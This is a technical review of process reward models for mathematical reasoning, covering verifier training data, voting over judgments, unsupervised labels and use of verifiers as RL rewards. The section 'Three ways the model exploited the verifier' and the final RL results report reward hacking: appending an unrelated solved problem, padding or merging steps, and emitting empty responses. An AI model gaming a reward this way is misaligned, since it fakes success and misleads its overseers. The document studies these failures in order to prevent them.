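QwQ-32B judged the solutions for both GenPRM-7B and ActPRM. GenPRM-7B scores 75.2 after training on 23,000 examples, and ActPRM scores 75.0 after 624,000 labels. GenPRM's data probably took more computation to produce, even though there was less of it. Its examples were filtered from about 47,000 solutions, with 64 completions generated per step. If those solutions were as long as ActPRM's, the completions would come to about 8 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 billion for ActPRM's judgments. Even after adjusting for the smaller size of the model that wrote them, the completions would still have taken about one and a half times as much computation as ActPRM's judgments, not counting QwQ-32B's work for GenPRM. ActPRM also takes far less computation to run, since it generates no text.

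Using a larger student improved the score only slightly. GenPRM-32B scores 77.6 with one reading, which is 2.4 points above the 7B version and 6 points below QwQ-32B, a judge of the same size. On these figures, anyone who has the compute to run a 32B verifier that writes out its reasoning would do better to prompt QwQ-32B directly.

### Labels from solvers and planners

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* that training on labels from a stronger language model merely distills that model. Their method, FoVer, takes labels from programs that can prove whether a step is valid. Z3, an automated solver, checks steps in formal logic, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, checks formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

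A small logic problem shows how a solver labels steps. Given the premises "if A then B", "if B then C", and A, a language model has to prove C. It first derives B from A and "if A then B", then claims that C follows from B and "if A then B". The solver tests each step by looking for a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. No such case exists for the first step, so it is valid. The second step is wrong because B and "if A then B" can both be true while C is false. C does follow from the original premises, but the step cites the wrong one. A Monte Carlo estimate would probably miss this error, and a hurried judge might too.

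FoVer's dataset has 40,000 such steps, half of them wrong. Training on it made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B better at ranking steps in ProcessBench, which contains only ordinary written mathematics. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. AUROC does not require the verifier to locate the first error or set an acceptance threshold, so these figures are weak evidence of how FoVer would score on F1.

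FoVer's training improved solution selection only slightly. When the verifiers picked one of seven solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. The baselines were the same models without PRM training, so FoVer may have drawn out an ability they already had, as ThinkPRM partly did. *VeriBound* (2026), a theoretical paper on PRMs trained with formal tools, notes that FoVer has no theoretical analysis of why its training carries over.

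*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) built a much larger dataset from planning puzzles such as stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban. A planning program finds the shortest solution from each position and grades other possible moves against it. An impossible move gets 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, one that must later be undone 0.5, a valid but wasteful one 0.75, and an optimal one 1. Templates turn the moves into English sentences. This produced almost a million graded steps without using a language model. However, most of the scale measures progress, so it marks down wasteful steps, which are not errors in a mathematical solution.

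Planning data teaches little about mathematics on its own. A 7B PRM trained only on it scored 18.4 on ProcessBench. Mixed with existing data, it helped most where that data was worst:

| Training data or starting PRM | F1 without planning data | F1 with planning data |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained further | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 97% of sound solutions and found only 21% of first errors. With planning data, it accepted 86% and found 31%. Any data that makes such a lenient verifier stricter is likely to raise its F1, so part of the gain may not come from planning. For the PRM trained on PRM800K, the improvement came from the two easier subsets, and the score on Omni-MATH fell slightly. On the two olympiad-level subsets, the share of first errors that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found rose by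 about 2 points, but the share of sound solutions it accepted fell by about 4. Its overall score barely changed.

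## ScalePRM and voting over repeated judgments

ThinkPRM and R-PRM used human labels to filter their training texts, and GenPRM used estimates based on known answers. ScalePRM checks a judgment only by having the same model judge the solution again and comparing the results. A method like this would also work on proofs and other problems without an answer key, as long as the model's mistakes vary from one judgment to the next.

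### Sixteen judgments per solution

Rahman and colleagues first posted the method in December 2025, under the name SPARK, and have since revised it. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, for 64,000 solutions in all. Qwen3-32B then labels the solutions, prompted to act as a teacher grading a student. It analyzes each step, marks it "correct" or "incorrect", and ends with a yes or no on the final answer. As in AURORA, a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong.

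The baseline uses one judgment per solution. The other methods spend more computation on each solution:

- **Outcome vote.** Qwen3-32B judges the solution 16 times, and the majority of the final verdicts wins. The pipeline keeps one judgment at random from the winning side, along with whatever step labels it contains.
- **Step vote.** The majority of the 16 judgments decides each step separately. The pipeline then keeps one judgment at random that matches the majority on every step.
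- **Critique.** Qwen3-32B judges the solution once, looks for mistakes in its own judgment, and merges the two into a single text that reads as if it had written it in one go.
- **Outcome vote with critique.** The pipeline applies the critique to the judgment that the outcome vote selected.

A step vote can fail to produce an example, because each of the 16 judgments may differ from the majority on at least one step. This was evidently rare, since about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions remained after filtering under each method.

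Like ThinkPRM's filter, voting compares only verdicts and lets faulty reasoning through. One of the prompt's two worked examples contains such reasoning. In it, a student miscalculates a power as 1.41907, then divides 60,000 by that number and gets 42,354. The sample verification marks the division wrong because it inherits the earlier error. But the division itself is also wrong, since the quotient should be about 42,281, and the verification omits this second error.

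### Which mistakes survive a vote

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the judge, reading the solution afresh for each vote, flags each step at a fixed rate. With 16 votes, a step is labeled "incorrect" if at least nine judgments flag it. The rates in this example are invented.

| Step | Flagged in a single judgment | Label right, one judgment | Label right, 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound algebra | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% |
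| Arithmetic slip | 70% | 70% | 93% |
| Theorem applied where its conditions fail | 20% | 20% | 0.1% |

Voting almost always corrects the occasional false alarm on the first step and corrects most of the misses on the second. On the third step, voting makes the label worse, as it can in AURORA. A single judgment catches the error one time in five, but the vote almost never does. Voting raises the average share of correct labels only from 60% to 64%.

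Rahman and colleagues checked their real labels by annotating 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the pipeline's labels. Single judgments matched their annotations on 76% of steps, and step votes matched on 89%. If the 16 judgments had been independent and each had been right 76% of the time, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Most of the remaining 11% must therefore be steps where the judge is usually wrong, or where the annotators were. For example, a judge that errs 16% of the time on 89% of steps and 90% of the time on the other 11% would produce about the same two figures. In that case, 16 votes would already remove almost all the random mistakes, and 100 votes would do little better.

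The check is small, and its steps are not independent. A judge that misses an early error can mislabel every step that builds on it, so 788 steps from 75 solutions provide much less evidence than 788 unrelated steps would. The percentages also don't distinguish missed errors from false alarms.

Other evidence on repeated judgments is mixed. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports a large benefit for a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Voting over eight judgments raised the model's average F1 across the four ProcessBench subsets from about 61 to 69. With voting, the model found 56% of first errors instead of 48%, and passed 90% of sound solutions instead of 85%.

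*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found almost no room for such a gain on LLMBar, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses to an instruction. When the same Qwen3 model voted repeatedly, the correlation between its votes was 0.94 to 0.97. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that K correlated votes are worth is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.95, 16 votes are equivalent to 1.05 independent ones. MiniMax models had correlations of about 0.7, which makes 16 votes equivalent to 1.4. ScalePRM's labels could not have improved from 76% to 89% if its judgments had been as repetitive as Qwen3's on LLMBar. Its judgments possibly varied more because checking ten steps in writing allows more random variation than choosing between two responses. Adding other models to the vote may not solve the problem, since the panel of nine in Kohli's study barely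 beat its best member, if at all.

### What voting adds to the verifier

Rahman and colleagues trained two generative PRMs from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One writes only verdicts, and the other also writes reasoning. The table gives each model's average F1 on ProcessBench.

| Labeling method | Calls to the judge per solution | Verdicts only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
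| Critique | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome vote | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome vote with critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step vote | 16 | **67.5** | **65.7** |
| Judge sees the reference answer | not stated | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Every method improves on single judgments, but the step vote beats the outcome vote by less than a point. With 3,400 test cases, chance can move an average score by about a point, so the order of the voting methods is uncertain. Critique is the efficient choice for the verdict-only verifier because it gives about half the benefit of a step vote with three calls instead of 16. Adding critique to an outcome vote barely improves one verifier's score and lowers the other's.

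Voting more than halved the share of steps on which the labels disagreed with the annotators, but it raised the verdict-only verifier's F1 by only 3.6 points. This may be because training on many single judgments already has an effect similar to voting. The verifier should learn the judge's more common verdict for each kind of step, as Qwen's judge-only PRM seems to have done, so occasional false alarms should matter only where the training data has too few similar steps to outweigh them.

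Judging more solutions once each may therefore be a better use of the same computation than voting. ScalePRM's voting took about a million judgments. Duan and colleagues reached 67.3 with single judgments of 100,000 solutions, and 75.0 with 624,000. The comparison is loose because they used a different judge and base model, but it suggests a missing baseline in which a ScalePRM verifier is trained on 16 times as many solutions, each judged once.

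The published comparisons also make 67.5 look stronger than it is. Rahman and colleagues compare it with GPT-4o (61.9) and a PRM trained on PRM800K (56.5), but their table omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5. The table also omits Qwen3-32B as a prompted judge, so it is unclear how much of the labeling model's ability the verifier acquired.

Writing out the reasoning lowered the ProcessBench score under every labeling method, whereas in GenPRM it added 15 points. This may be partly because GenPRM started from a model that could already reason at length, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could not. That can't be the whole explanation, because R-PRM also started from an ordinary model and gained about 5 points from a single written analysis.

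### Does the reference answer mislead the judge?

Verifiers trained on labels that Qwen3-32B made with the reference answer in its prompt performed slightly worse than those trained on step votes made without it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which a judge given the answer marks flawed steps correct when the solution reaches that answer and marks sound steps incorrect when it doesn't.

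The result supports this account only if both conditions used the same number of judgments. Rahman and colleagues give the number for every method except this one, which they describe in the main text and appendix only as a judge that has the known answer when it checks a solution. The most natural reading is that it checks each solution once.

If so, the fair comparison is with a single judgment made without the answer, and the reference answer raised F1 from 63.9 to 66.4 for the verdict-only verifier and from 59.8 to 63.2 for the one that writes reasoning. Both verifiers improved on all four subsets. These gains are well over half of those from a step vote, with a sixteenth of the calls. If the reference condition did use 16 judgments, then seeing the answer lowered F1 by 1.1 and 2.5 points, and the first drop could be due to chance.

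The scores on the separate subsets don't show signs of anchoring either. Wrong steps behind right answers become more common as problems get harder, so if the reference answer led the judge to approve them, its disadvantage against step votes should grow with difficulty. Averaged over the two verifiers, the disadvantage is 1.7 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on MATH, 2.3 on OlympiadBench and 1.4 on Omni-MATH, where anchoring should have the largest effect.

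Anchoring may still occur. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must contain an error, and a judge given the reference answer may mark a correct step as the error. The best test would be to compare reference-guided labels with human ones, separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. The 788 annotated steps would have allowed this comparison, but Rahman and colleagues report agreement only for single judgments and step votes. Unlike AURORA, they also did not combine voting with the reference answer, so their experiments don't show whether the combination works better than either method alone.

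### Labels from a model of the verifier's own size

In another run, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, judged them, and served as the starting point for the verifier. Training on its single judgments gave an F1 of 61.8, and training on its step votes gave 65.1, which is higher than the 63.9 from single judgments by Qwen3-32B. But if computation is proportional to model size, 16 judgments by the smaller model take seven times as much computation as one by the larger model.

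More surprisingly, both verifiers outscore the judge that labeled their training data. Prompted directly, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores 52.2 on ProcessBench, 13 points below the verifier trained on its step votes and almost 10 below the one trained on its single judgments. Unlike the earlier verifiers that outscored their judges, ScalePRM's was trained without known answers or human labels.

Some of the gap may come from the prompt. The 52.2 was measured with the standard ProcessBench prompt, while ScalePRM's prompt includes worked examples and an instruction to judge every step. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing the prompt changed QwQ-32B-Preview's score by more than 25 points, so Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct may have judged steps better in ScalePRM's pipeline than its score suggests.

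The rest may come from averaging. When a judge makes many random mistakes, a single judgment is less accurate than the judge can be, and both voting and training can recover some of that accuracy. The effect can be large: in *DeepCritic*, voting over eight judgments added seven points. Testing Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ProcessBench with ScalePRM's prompt, once with a single judgment and once with 16, would show how much each explanation contributes. Neither explanation requires the verifier to detect errors that its judge consistently misses.

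### The verifier as a reward

Rahman and colleagues next used their verifiers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned it on 113,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which taught it to mark its steps and final answer in a fixed format. They then applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to 17,000 problems. In this method, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, here 16, and learns from how each one compares with the rest:

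Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage Aᵢ determines how strongly training makes solution i more likely, or less likely if Aᵢ is negative. In the main version, the reward rᵢ is 1 if the verifier's final verdict is "yes" and the format is valid, and 0 otherwise. If 4 of 16 solutions get a reward of 1, those four have an advantage of 1.73 and the other twelve have −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

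The table compares this with a reward for matching the known answer. The first column covers the three benchmarks that Rahman and colleagues tracked during training (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). The other two columns cover six benchmarks. One uses the model's single most likely answer, and the other averages the published results for 16 sampled answers.

| Source of the reward | Three benchmarks | Six benchmarks, one answer | Six benchmarks, 16 answers |
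|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Coin flip | 29.7% | none | none |
| Verifier that gives only a final verdict | 33.5% | none | none |
| Verifier with step verdicts only | 34.0% | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Known answer | 38.0% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Verifier with reasoning | **41.1%** | **47.4%** | **45.2%** |

The verifier that writes reasoning gave the best results on every measure, although it scored 1.8 points lower on ProcessBench than the one that writes only verdicts. ProcessBench requires the verifier to identify the exact step that is wrong, but this reward uses only the verdict on the whole solution. A verifier that rejects a bad solution for the wrong step is marked wrong on ProcessBench but still gives the right reward. The solutions also change during training, and a verifier that writes out its reasoning for each step may judge unfamiliar ones more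 accurately. On the three tracked benchmarks, step verdicts without reasoning were hardly better than a final verdict alone.

The reasoning verifier leads the verdict-only verifier by 7 points on the three benchmarks, but by 3.3 points on six benchmarks with one answer per problem. The single-answer figures are noisy because each AIME competition has only 30 problems, and the reasoning verifier's lead over known answers amounts to one extra problem in each year's competition. The results for 16 answers are more reliable. In those, the reasoning verifier leads known answers by 3.7 points, and the verdict-only verifier falls slightly behind them.

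Surprisingly, a fallible verifier beat a perfect check of the final answer. The verifier can reject solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which the answer check rewards in full. It also carries some of Qwen3-32B's knowledge, so the model it trains learns indirectly from a larger one. Rewarding only solutions that both the verifier and the answer check accept could separate these two effects. The coin-flip control produced no improvement, which is reassuring because Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models can improve even on random rewards.

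### Three ways the model exploited the verifier

These results depend on constraints that Rahman and colleagues added after earlier runs went wrong. In the most damaging exploit, the model failed at the task, then added and solved an unrelated problem, and the verifier approved the whole response. On one question about the length of a walk, the model answered 2.5 when the right answer was 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. Both step verifiers were giving nearly perfect rewards within 50 to 100 training steps, while the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. The fix was to give no reward unless the response contained exactly one answer, in the required format, with nothing after it.

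The second exploit was to write more steps. In one version of the reward, 40% came from the share of steps that the verifier marked correct:

r = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

The model learned to break simple operations into many trivial steps, so that each mistake lowers the reward less. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. The longer solution wrongly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16. In a 39-step solution, an error like this lowers the step-based part of the reward by only about 0.01. This version of the reward gave the worst results of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried.

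A more careful design, *selective advantage*, also failed because of padding. It reinforces only the steps marked correct in solutions with a positive advantage, and penalizes only the steps marked incorrect in solutions with a negative advantage. As solutions grew longer, the verifier flagged very few steps, so there was little to select.

In the third exploit, which arose with another version of the reward, the model did the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step. Each step earned +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, so each step of a sound ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a single-step solution earned 1 if the verifier approved it. The verifier usually did, because it treated the block as several steps and tended to mark the first one correct.

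Step penalties stopped the model from padding or merging its steps. With these penalties, selective advantage reached 44.0% on the three tracked benchmarks, 3 points above the reward based on the final verdict alone. The version that encouraged single-step solutions reached 41.2%, almost the same as the final-verdict reward. Step labels can therefore improve the reward, but they also give the model more ways to exploit it.

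All three exploits depend on how the verifier reads a response or how the formula counts its steps, and format rules can block them. Such rules would not stop a model from learning to use the kinds of false step that the verifier consistently accepts. The gains on held-out problems show that this did not ruin training here, but test accuracy measures only final answers, so it would not reveal a gradual increase in bad reasoning that still leads to the right answer.

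Rahman and colleagues also tested voting as a direct reward, without a verifier. They rewarded each solution whose final answer matched the most common answer among the 16. For about 150 training steps this worked as well as using known answers, but then accuracy collapsed as the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting is safer for labeling because Qwen3-32B makes its judgments before training starts and isn't rewarded for agreement.

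### Choosing a verifier by its agreement with a stronger judge

The ScalePRM verifier that scored higher on ProcessBench was the worse one for reinforcement learning, so a better way to choose a verifier would be useful. One option is to measure how often a verifier agrees with a stronger judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on written answers in medicine, law and finance. Its verifiers were prompted language models that graded each answer against a rubric, so the study did not use step labels.

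A rubric lists weighted criteria, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive weight. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling an unconscious person's companion to call an ambulance and −5 for inaccurate information. An answer that gives this advice but also includes inaccurate information earns (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5.

Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as graders and chose 12 to train Qwen3 models with GRPO. They measured how well each grader agreed with three reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on a fixed set of answers, and they also scored the trained models. The table shows some of the results on medical questions. The agreement column gives an F1 for individual criteria, from 0 to 1, which is unrelated to ProcessBench F1.

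| Verifier used in training | Agreement with reference judges | Score of trained 8B model | Score of trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | none |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| *No training* | none | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Grok 4.20 agreed with the reference judges less than gpt-oss-20b did, but it trained a much better 8B model. The weakest verifier, LFM2 24B, did have the lowest agreement. The 1.7B model trained with it collapsed, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. But Qwen3-8B had reasonable agreement, matching Gemma 4 26B, and training with it still ruined both models. Plesner and colleagues could not determine why.

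A verifier's agreement with the reference judges is still informative. In an exploratory analysis that excluded Qwen3-8B as a verifier, accuracy against those judges accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores associated with the choice of verifier. Small differences in the table mean little, because Plesner and colleagues did not repeat their runs under controlled conditions and the reference judges are themselves language models.

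On average across the three fields, Gemma 4 26B came within a point of the best verifier on a 100-point scale. Grading 1,000 medical answers with it cost 45 cents, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a model with any of the reference judges, so they don't know what the more expensive grading would have achieved.

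Their rewards are also less sensitive to the verifier's mistakes than ScalePRM's. Each reward is a weighted total of 11 to 18 verdicts on average, so one wrong verdict usually changes it only a little. And because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, a verifier that scores every answer too high by the same amount gives the same training signal as an accurate one. ScalePRM's main reward is a single yes or no, so one wrong verdict reverses the reward for the whole solution, and a verifier lenient enough to accept all 16 solutions gives no signal.

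## uPRM and labels from a model's own probabilities

ScalePRM avoids human labels and known answers by having a model write 16 judgments of each solution and counting the votes. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also drop the written judgments in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. Their verifier, uPRM, learns from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a plus or minus mark after each step. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplies these probabilities and is also the starting point for the verifier, so uPRM does not learn from a stronger model.

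### A score for each possible first error

The prompt tells the model to act as a strict judge of mathematical reasoning and to answer each step with only "+" or "−". To score the claim that the first error is at step j, Gadetsky and colleagues insert a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j, and cut the solution off there. To score the claim that there is no error, they insert a plus after every step. They then read the probability the model gives each inserted mark.

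Let pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ be the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t, rescaled to sum to 1. For a solution with T steps, the scores are

S(j) = log p₁⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

S(none) = log p₁⁺ + … + log p_T⁺

Suppose the model gives the three steps of a solution a 90%, 60% and 60% chance of being correct.

| First error | Marks | Product of probabilities | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
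| Step 1 | − | 0.1 = 0.100 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.360 | **−1.02** |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.216 | −1.53 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 | −1.13 |

The four products add up to 1, so the scores are the logarithms of a probability distribution over positions. Step 2 has the highest score even though the model gives it a better than even chance of being correct. Because the probabilities multiply across steps, "none" tends to score lower in longer solutions. If the model gives each of nine steps an 80% chance of being correct, "none" gets 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, which is less than the 0.20 for an error at step 1.

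### Scoring many solutions together

A model that sees one solution at a time has no examples of how to apply the marks. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore put about 13 solutions and their candidate marks, with 80 steps in total, into one long prompt. The joint score is the average of the solutions' scores, but each probability now also depends on the earlier solutions and their marks, which serve as worked examples. A set of marks scores well if the model can predict the later marks from the earlier ones. Marking a sign error as wrong in one solution and the same error as correct in the next makes the marks hard to predict, so the joint score favors consistent labeling.

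*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses a similar principle to label whole answers. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from the others. The labels must also follow simple rules, for example that two different answers to a problem cannot both be right.

If labels are scored only on consistency, giving every solution the same label can score best. After a dozen solutions with nothing but plus marks, a language model assigns high probability to more plus marks whatever the next solution contains. As an invented example, suppose the true labels average −0.60 per solution, while "no error" scores −1.3 on the first of 13 solutions, −0.5 on the second and −0.05 on each of the rest. Labeling every solution "no error" then averages −0.18, well above the true labels. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) had already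 addressed this problem for ordinary classification in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, by rewarding the model for using a variety of answers across the dataset.

For uPRM, the degenerate labelings were "error at step 1" everywhere and "no error" everywhere. The correction gives a solution with T steps the weight

W = 1 + ½ log(T + 1)

and adds up the weights of all solutions that have either of those two labels. If the sum exceeds three-quarters of the batch's total weight, the excess, divided by the number of solutions, comes off the joint score. For 13 six-step solutions, each weight is 1.97, and calling everything sound costs 0.49 per solution. In the invented example, that lowers the bad labeling from −0.18 to −0.67, below the true one.

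The correction needs no labels, but it assumes that enough of the solutions contain mistakes. If 12 of 13 solutions really are sound, it penalizes the true labeling too. This matters little for uPRM's training data, which is the PRM800K solutions without their labels, if enough of them go wrong partway through. It could matter more for solutions by a strong model that rarely makes mistakes.

### The training objective

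The verifier is the same 14B model with a scoring head and a small set of trainable weights added to its layers. It reads each solution separately and gives every step a probability of being correct. Multiplying these as in the table gives a probability pₙ(j) for each position j in solution n. During training, the verifier samples a position for each solution in the batch, the original model scores the resulting marks, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring choices more likely. The objective is to maximize

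E[S(j₁, …, j_N)] + (γ/N) Σₙ Hₙ, where Hₙ = −Σⱼ pₙ(j) log pₙ(j)

Hₙ is the entropy, which is highest when the verifier spreads its probability evenly over all positions. Including it keeps the verifier from settling on one answer too early. With γ = 1, entropy fell almost to zero by step 400 of 1,000, while the joint score rose higher than in any other run. With γ = 9, the verifier's probabilities stayed close to uniform and it learned little. Gadetsky and colleagues chose γ = 3 from the training curves, which also required no labels.

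The objective also implies that, to do much better than the judge, the verifier has to learn from how a label on one solution affects the scores of the others. If each solution were alone in its batch, and the correction did not apply, the best possible verifier would have pₙ(j) proportional to exp(S(j)/γ). For the three-step example with γ = 3, this gives 0.19, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.28, which is flatter than the judge's distribution but has the same order. The verifier would therefore name the same step as the judge, unless averaging over similar steps improved its choice. Training a verifier on batches of one solution would test this, but Gadetsky and colleagues compare uPRM only with the untrained judge.

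Training took 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on the human labels. The long shared prompt is needed only in training.

### How much of the gain was already in the model

Gadetsky and colleagues report improvements of up to 15 percentage points on ProcessBench over the same model used as a judge. The 15-point gain is in first errors found on Omni-MATH, and the largest gain in F1 is about 13 points. Their judge treats each solution separately and picks the highest-scoring position without writing any reasoning, which puts it at a severe disadvantage. Zheng and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they tested the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a prompt that lets it write a critique first. The table includes its results from a single deterministic critique.

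| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First errors found** | | | | | |
| Judge, marks only | 37% | 33% | 22% | 19% | 28% |
| uPRM | 44% | 41% | 35% | 34% | 39% |
| Judge, written critique | 48% | 40% | 31% | 27% | 37% |
| **Sound solutions passed** | | | | | |
| Judge, marks only | 75% | 61% | 46% | 44% | 57% |
| uPRM | 89% | 72% | 55% | 48% | 66% |
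| Judge, written critique | 94% | 87% | 76% | 73% | 82% |
| **F1** | | | | | |
| Judge, marks only | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Judge, written critique | 63.3 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 | 50.5 |

Prompting the model to write a critique raises its F1 by 13 points, and uPRM's training raises it by 11. These similar gains support the view that training drew out an ability the model already had, as ThinkPRM's thousand examples probably did. They also make uPRM's main result less impressive, since prompting alone achieves slightly more. uPRM's advantage is speed, because it gets most of the benefit of a written critique in a single pass.

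On the two olympiad-level subsets, uPRM finds more errors than the written critique does, but it also rejects about half of the sound solutions.

Written judgments also seem to make better labels than the probabilities of bare marks. The ScalePRM verifier trained on this 14B model's written judgments did much better on ProcessBench than uPRM, although the two were trained on different solutions. The 7B PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels also beat uPRM, but it started from a model specialized in mathematics.

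In distillation, a verifier's improvement over its starting model therefore doesn't show that it learned anything from its judge. An experiment by Wen and colleagues also supports this. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to recognize correct solutions to GSM8K problems. It reached 78.1% accuracy with correct labels, 77.0% with its own mutually consistent labels and 75.1% with labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model. On a test of common misconceptions, the 70B Llama reached 92.0%, 90.9% and 81.9%, respectively. Both tasks required one verdict per answer, so the result may not hold for locating errors.

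### Consistent mistakes

The joint score rewards the labeling rule that the model can follow most easily, whether or not the labels are true. Only the prompt's wording directs it towards mathematical correctness. If the model always accepts a certain false identity, labeling that identity correct is consistent, and training will reinforce the mistake. Monte Carlo labels could expose the mistake if it led to a wrong final answer, but uPRM doesn't check final answers.

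To show this limit, Wen and colleagues built a task in which the preferred poems were those that mentioned the sun, but they didn't tell the model this. Their method did no better than random guessing because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A subtler failure occurs when the model finds a consistent rule, but the wrong one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods, though not uPRM, on pairs of GSM8K solutions. In some versions, one solution had extra punctuation or a note that a character agreed with it. These features were unrelated to correctness, but the most noticeable ones made the methods less accurate. The methods were also less accurate when nearly all the training examples had the same true label, which is when uPRM's correction would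 penalize the right answer.

uPRM's strictness on hard problems could be a mild case of following the wrong rule. It passes 89% of sound solutions on GSM8K and 48% on Omni-MATH, a much steeper fall than the written critique's 94% to 73%. A model that is unsure about unfamiliar mathematics may give low probabilities to plus marks there, and consistent marking would turn that uncertainty into a rule. Checking whether uPRM rejects sound steps more often when the problem merely looks difficult would help to settle this.

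### Choosing among solutions

uPRM chose among eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated for each problem. Its choices were correct 60.1% of the time on average across MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including one that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels using the same 14B base model as uPRM (60.0%). Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 69.1%.

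This tie says little about finding errors. Math-Shepherd's verifier scored 60.4% here, and it scores only 31.5 on ProcessBench.

uPRM beat majority voting most clearly when the solutions came from small models. Gadetsky and colleagues sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and also used uPRM to steer a tree search. The search beat majority voting by 6.9 points, and ordinary Best-of-N beat it by about 4. For larger models majority voting was hard to beat, and the tree search did worse. The small-model result is also less useful than it looks, because anyone who can run a 14B verifier can run a better solver. Llama's accuracy rose from 14.6% with one solution to 31.7% with 256, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.6% with eight solutions and uPRM choosing among them.

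### uPRM as a reward

For reinforcement learning, Gadetsky and colleagues used the method from *Stop Summation* (2025), which bases a solution's reward on its worst step instead of the sum over all steps. Each step reward rᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/0.1). With rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the second step gets nearly all the weight and the total is about 0.20. Adding correct but unnecessary steps therefore does not increase the total.

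They trained three Qwen models, with three runs for each reward. The table averages accuracy over the same three benchmarks. An asterisk means that the model ended up exploiting the verifier in at least one run, so the figure uses the last checkpoint before that happened.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 47.7% | 52.6% | 43.2% |
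| PRM trained on human labels | collapsed | collapsed | 45.8%* |
| The same, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 47.2%* | collapsed | 46.5%* |
| uPRM | 48.6%* | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| uPRM, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 48.2%* | 54.1% | 47.2% |

Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed all 532 training steps with uPRM as the only reward and showed no sign of exploiting it. When the reward came from the PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 steps, after learning to produce empty or nearly empty responses, which that PRM scored at about 0.65.

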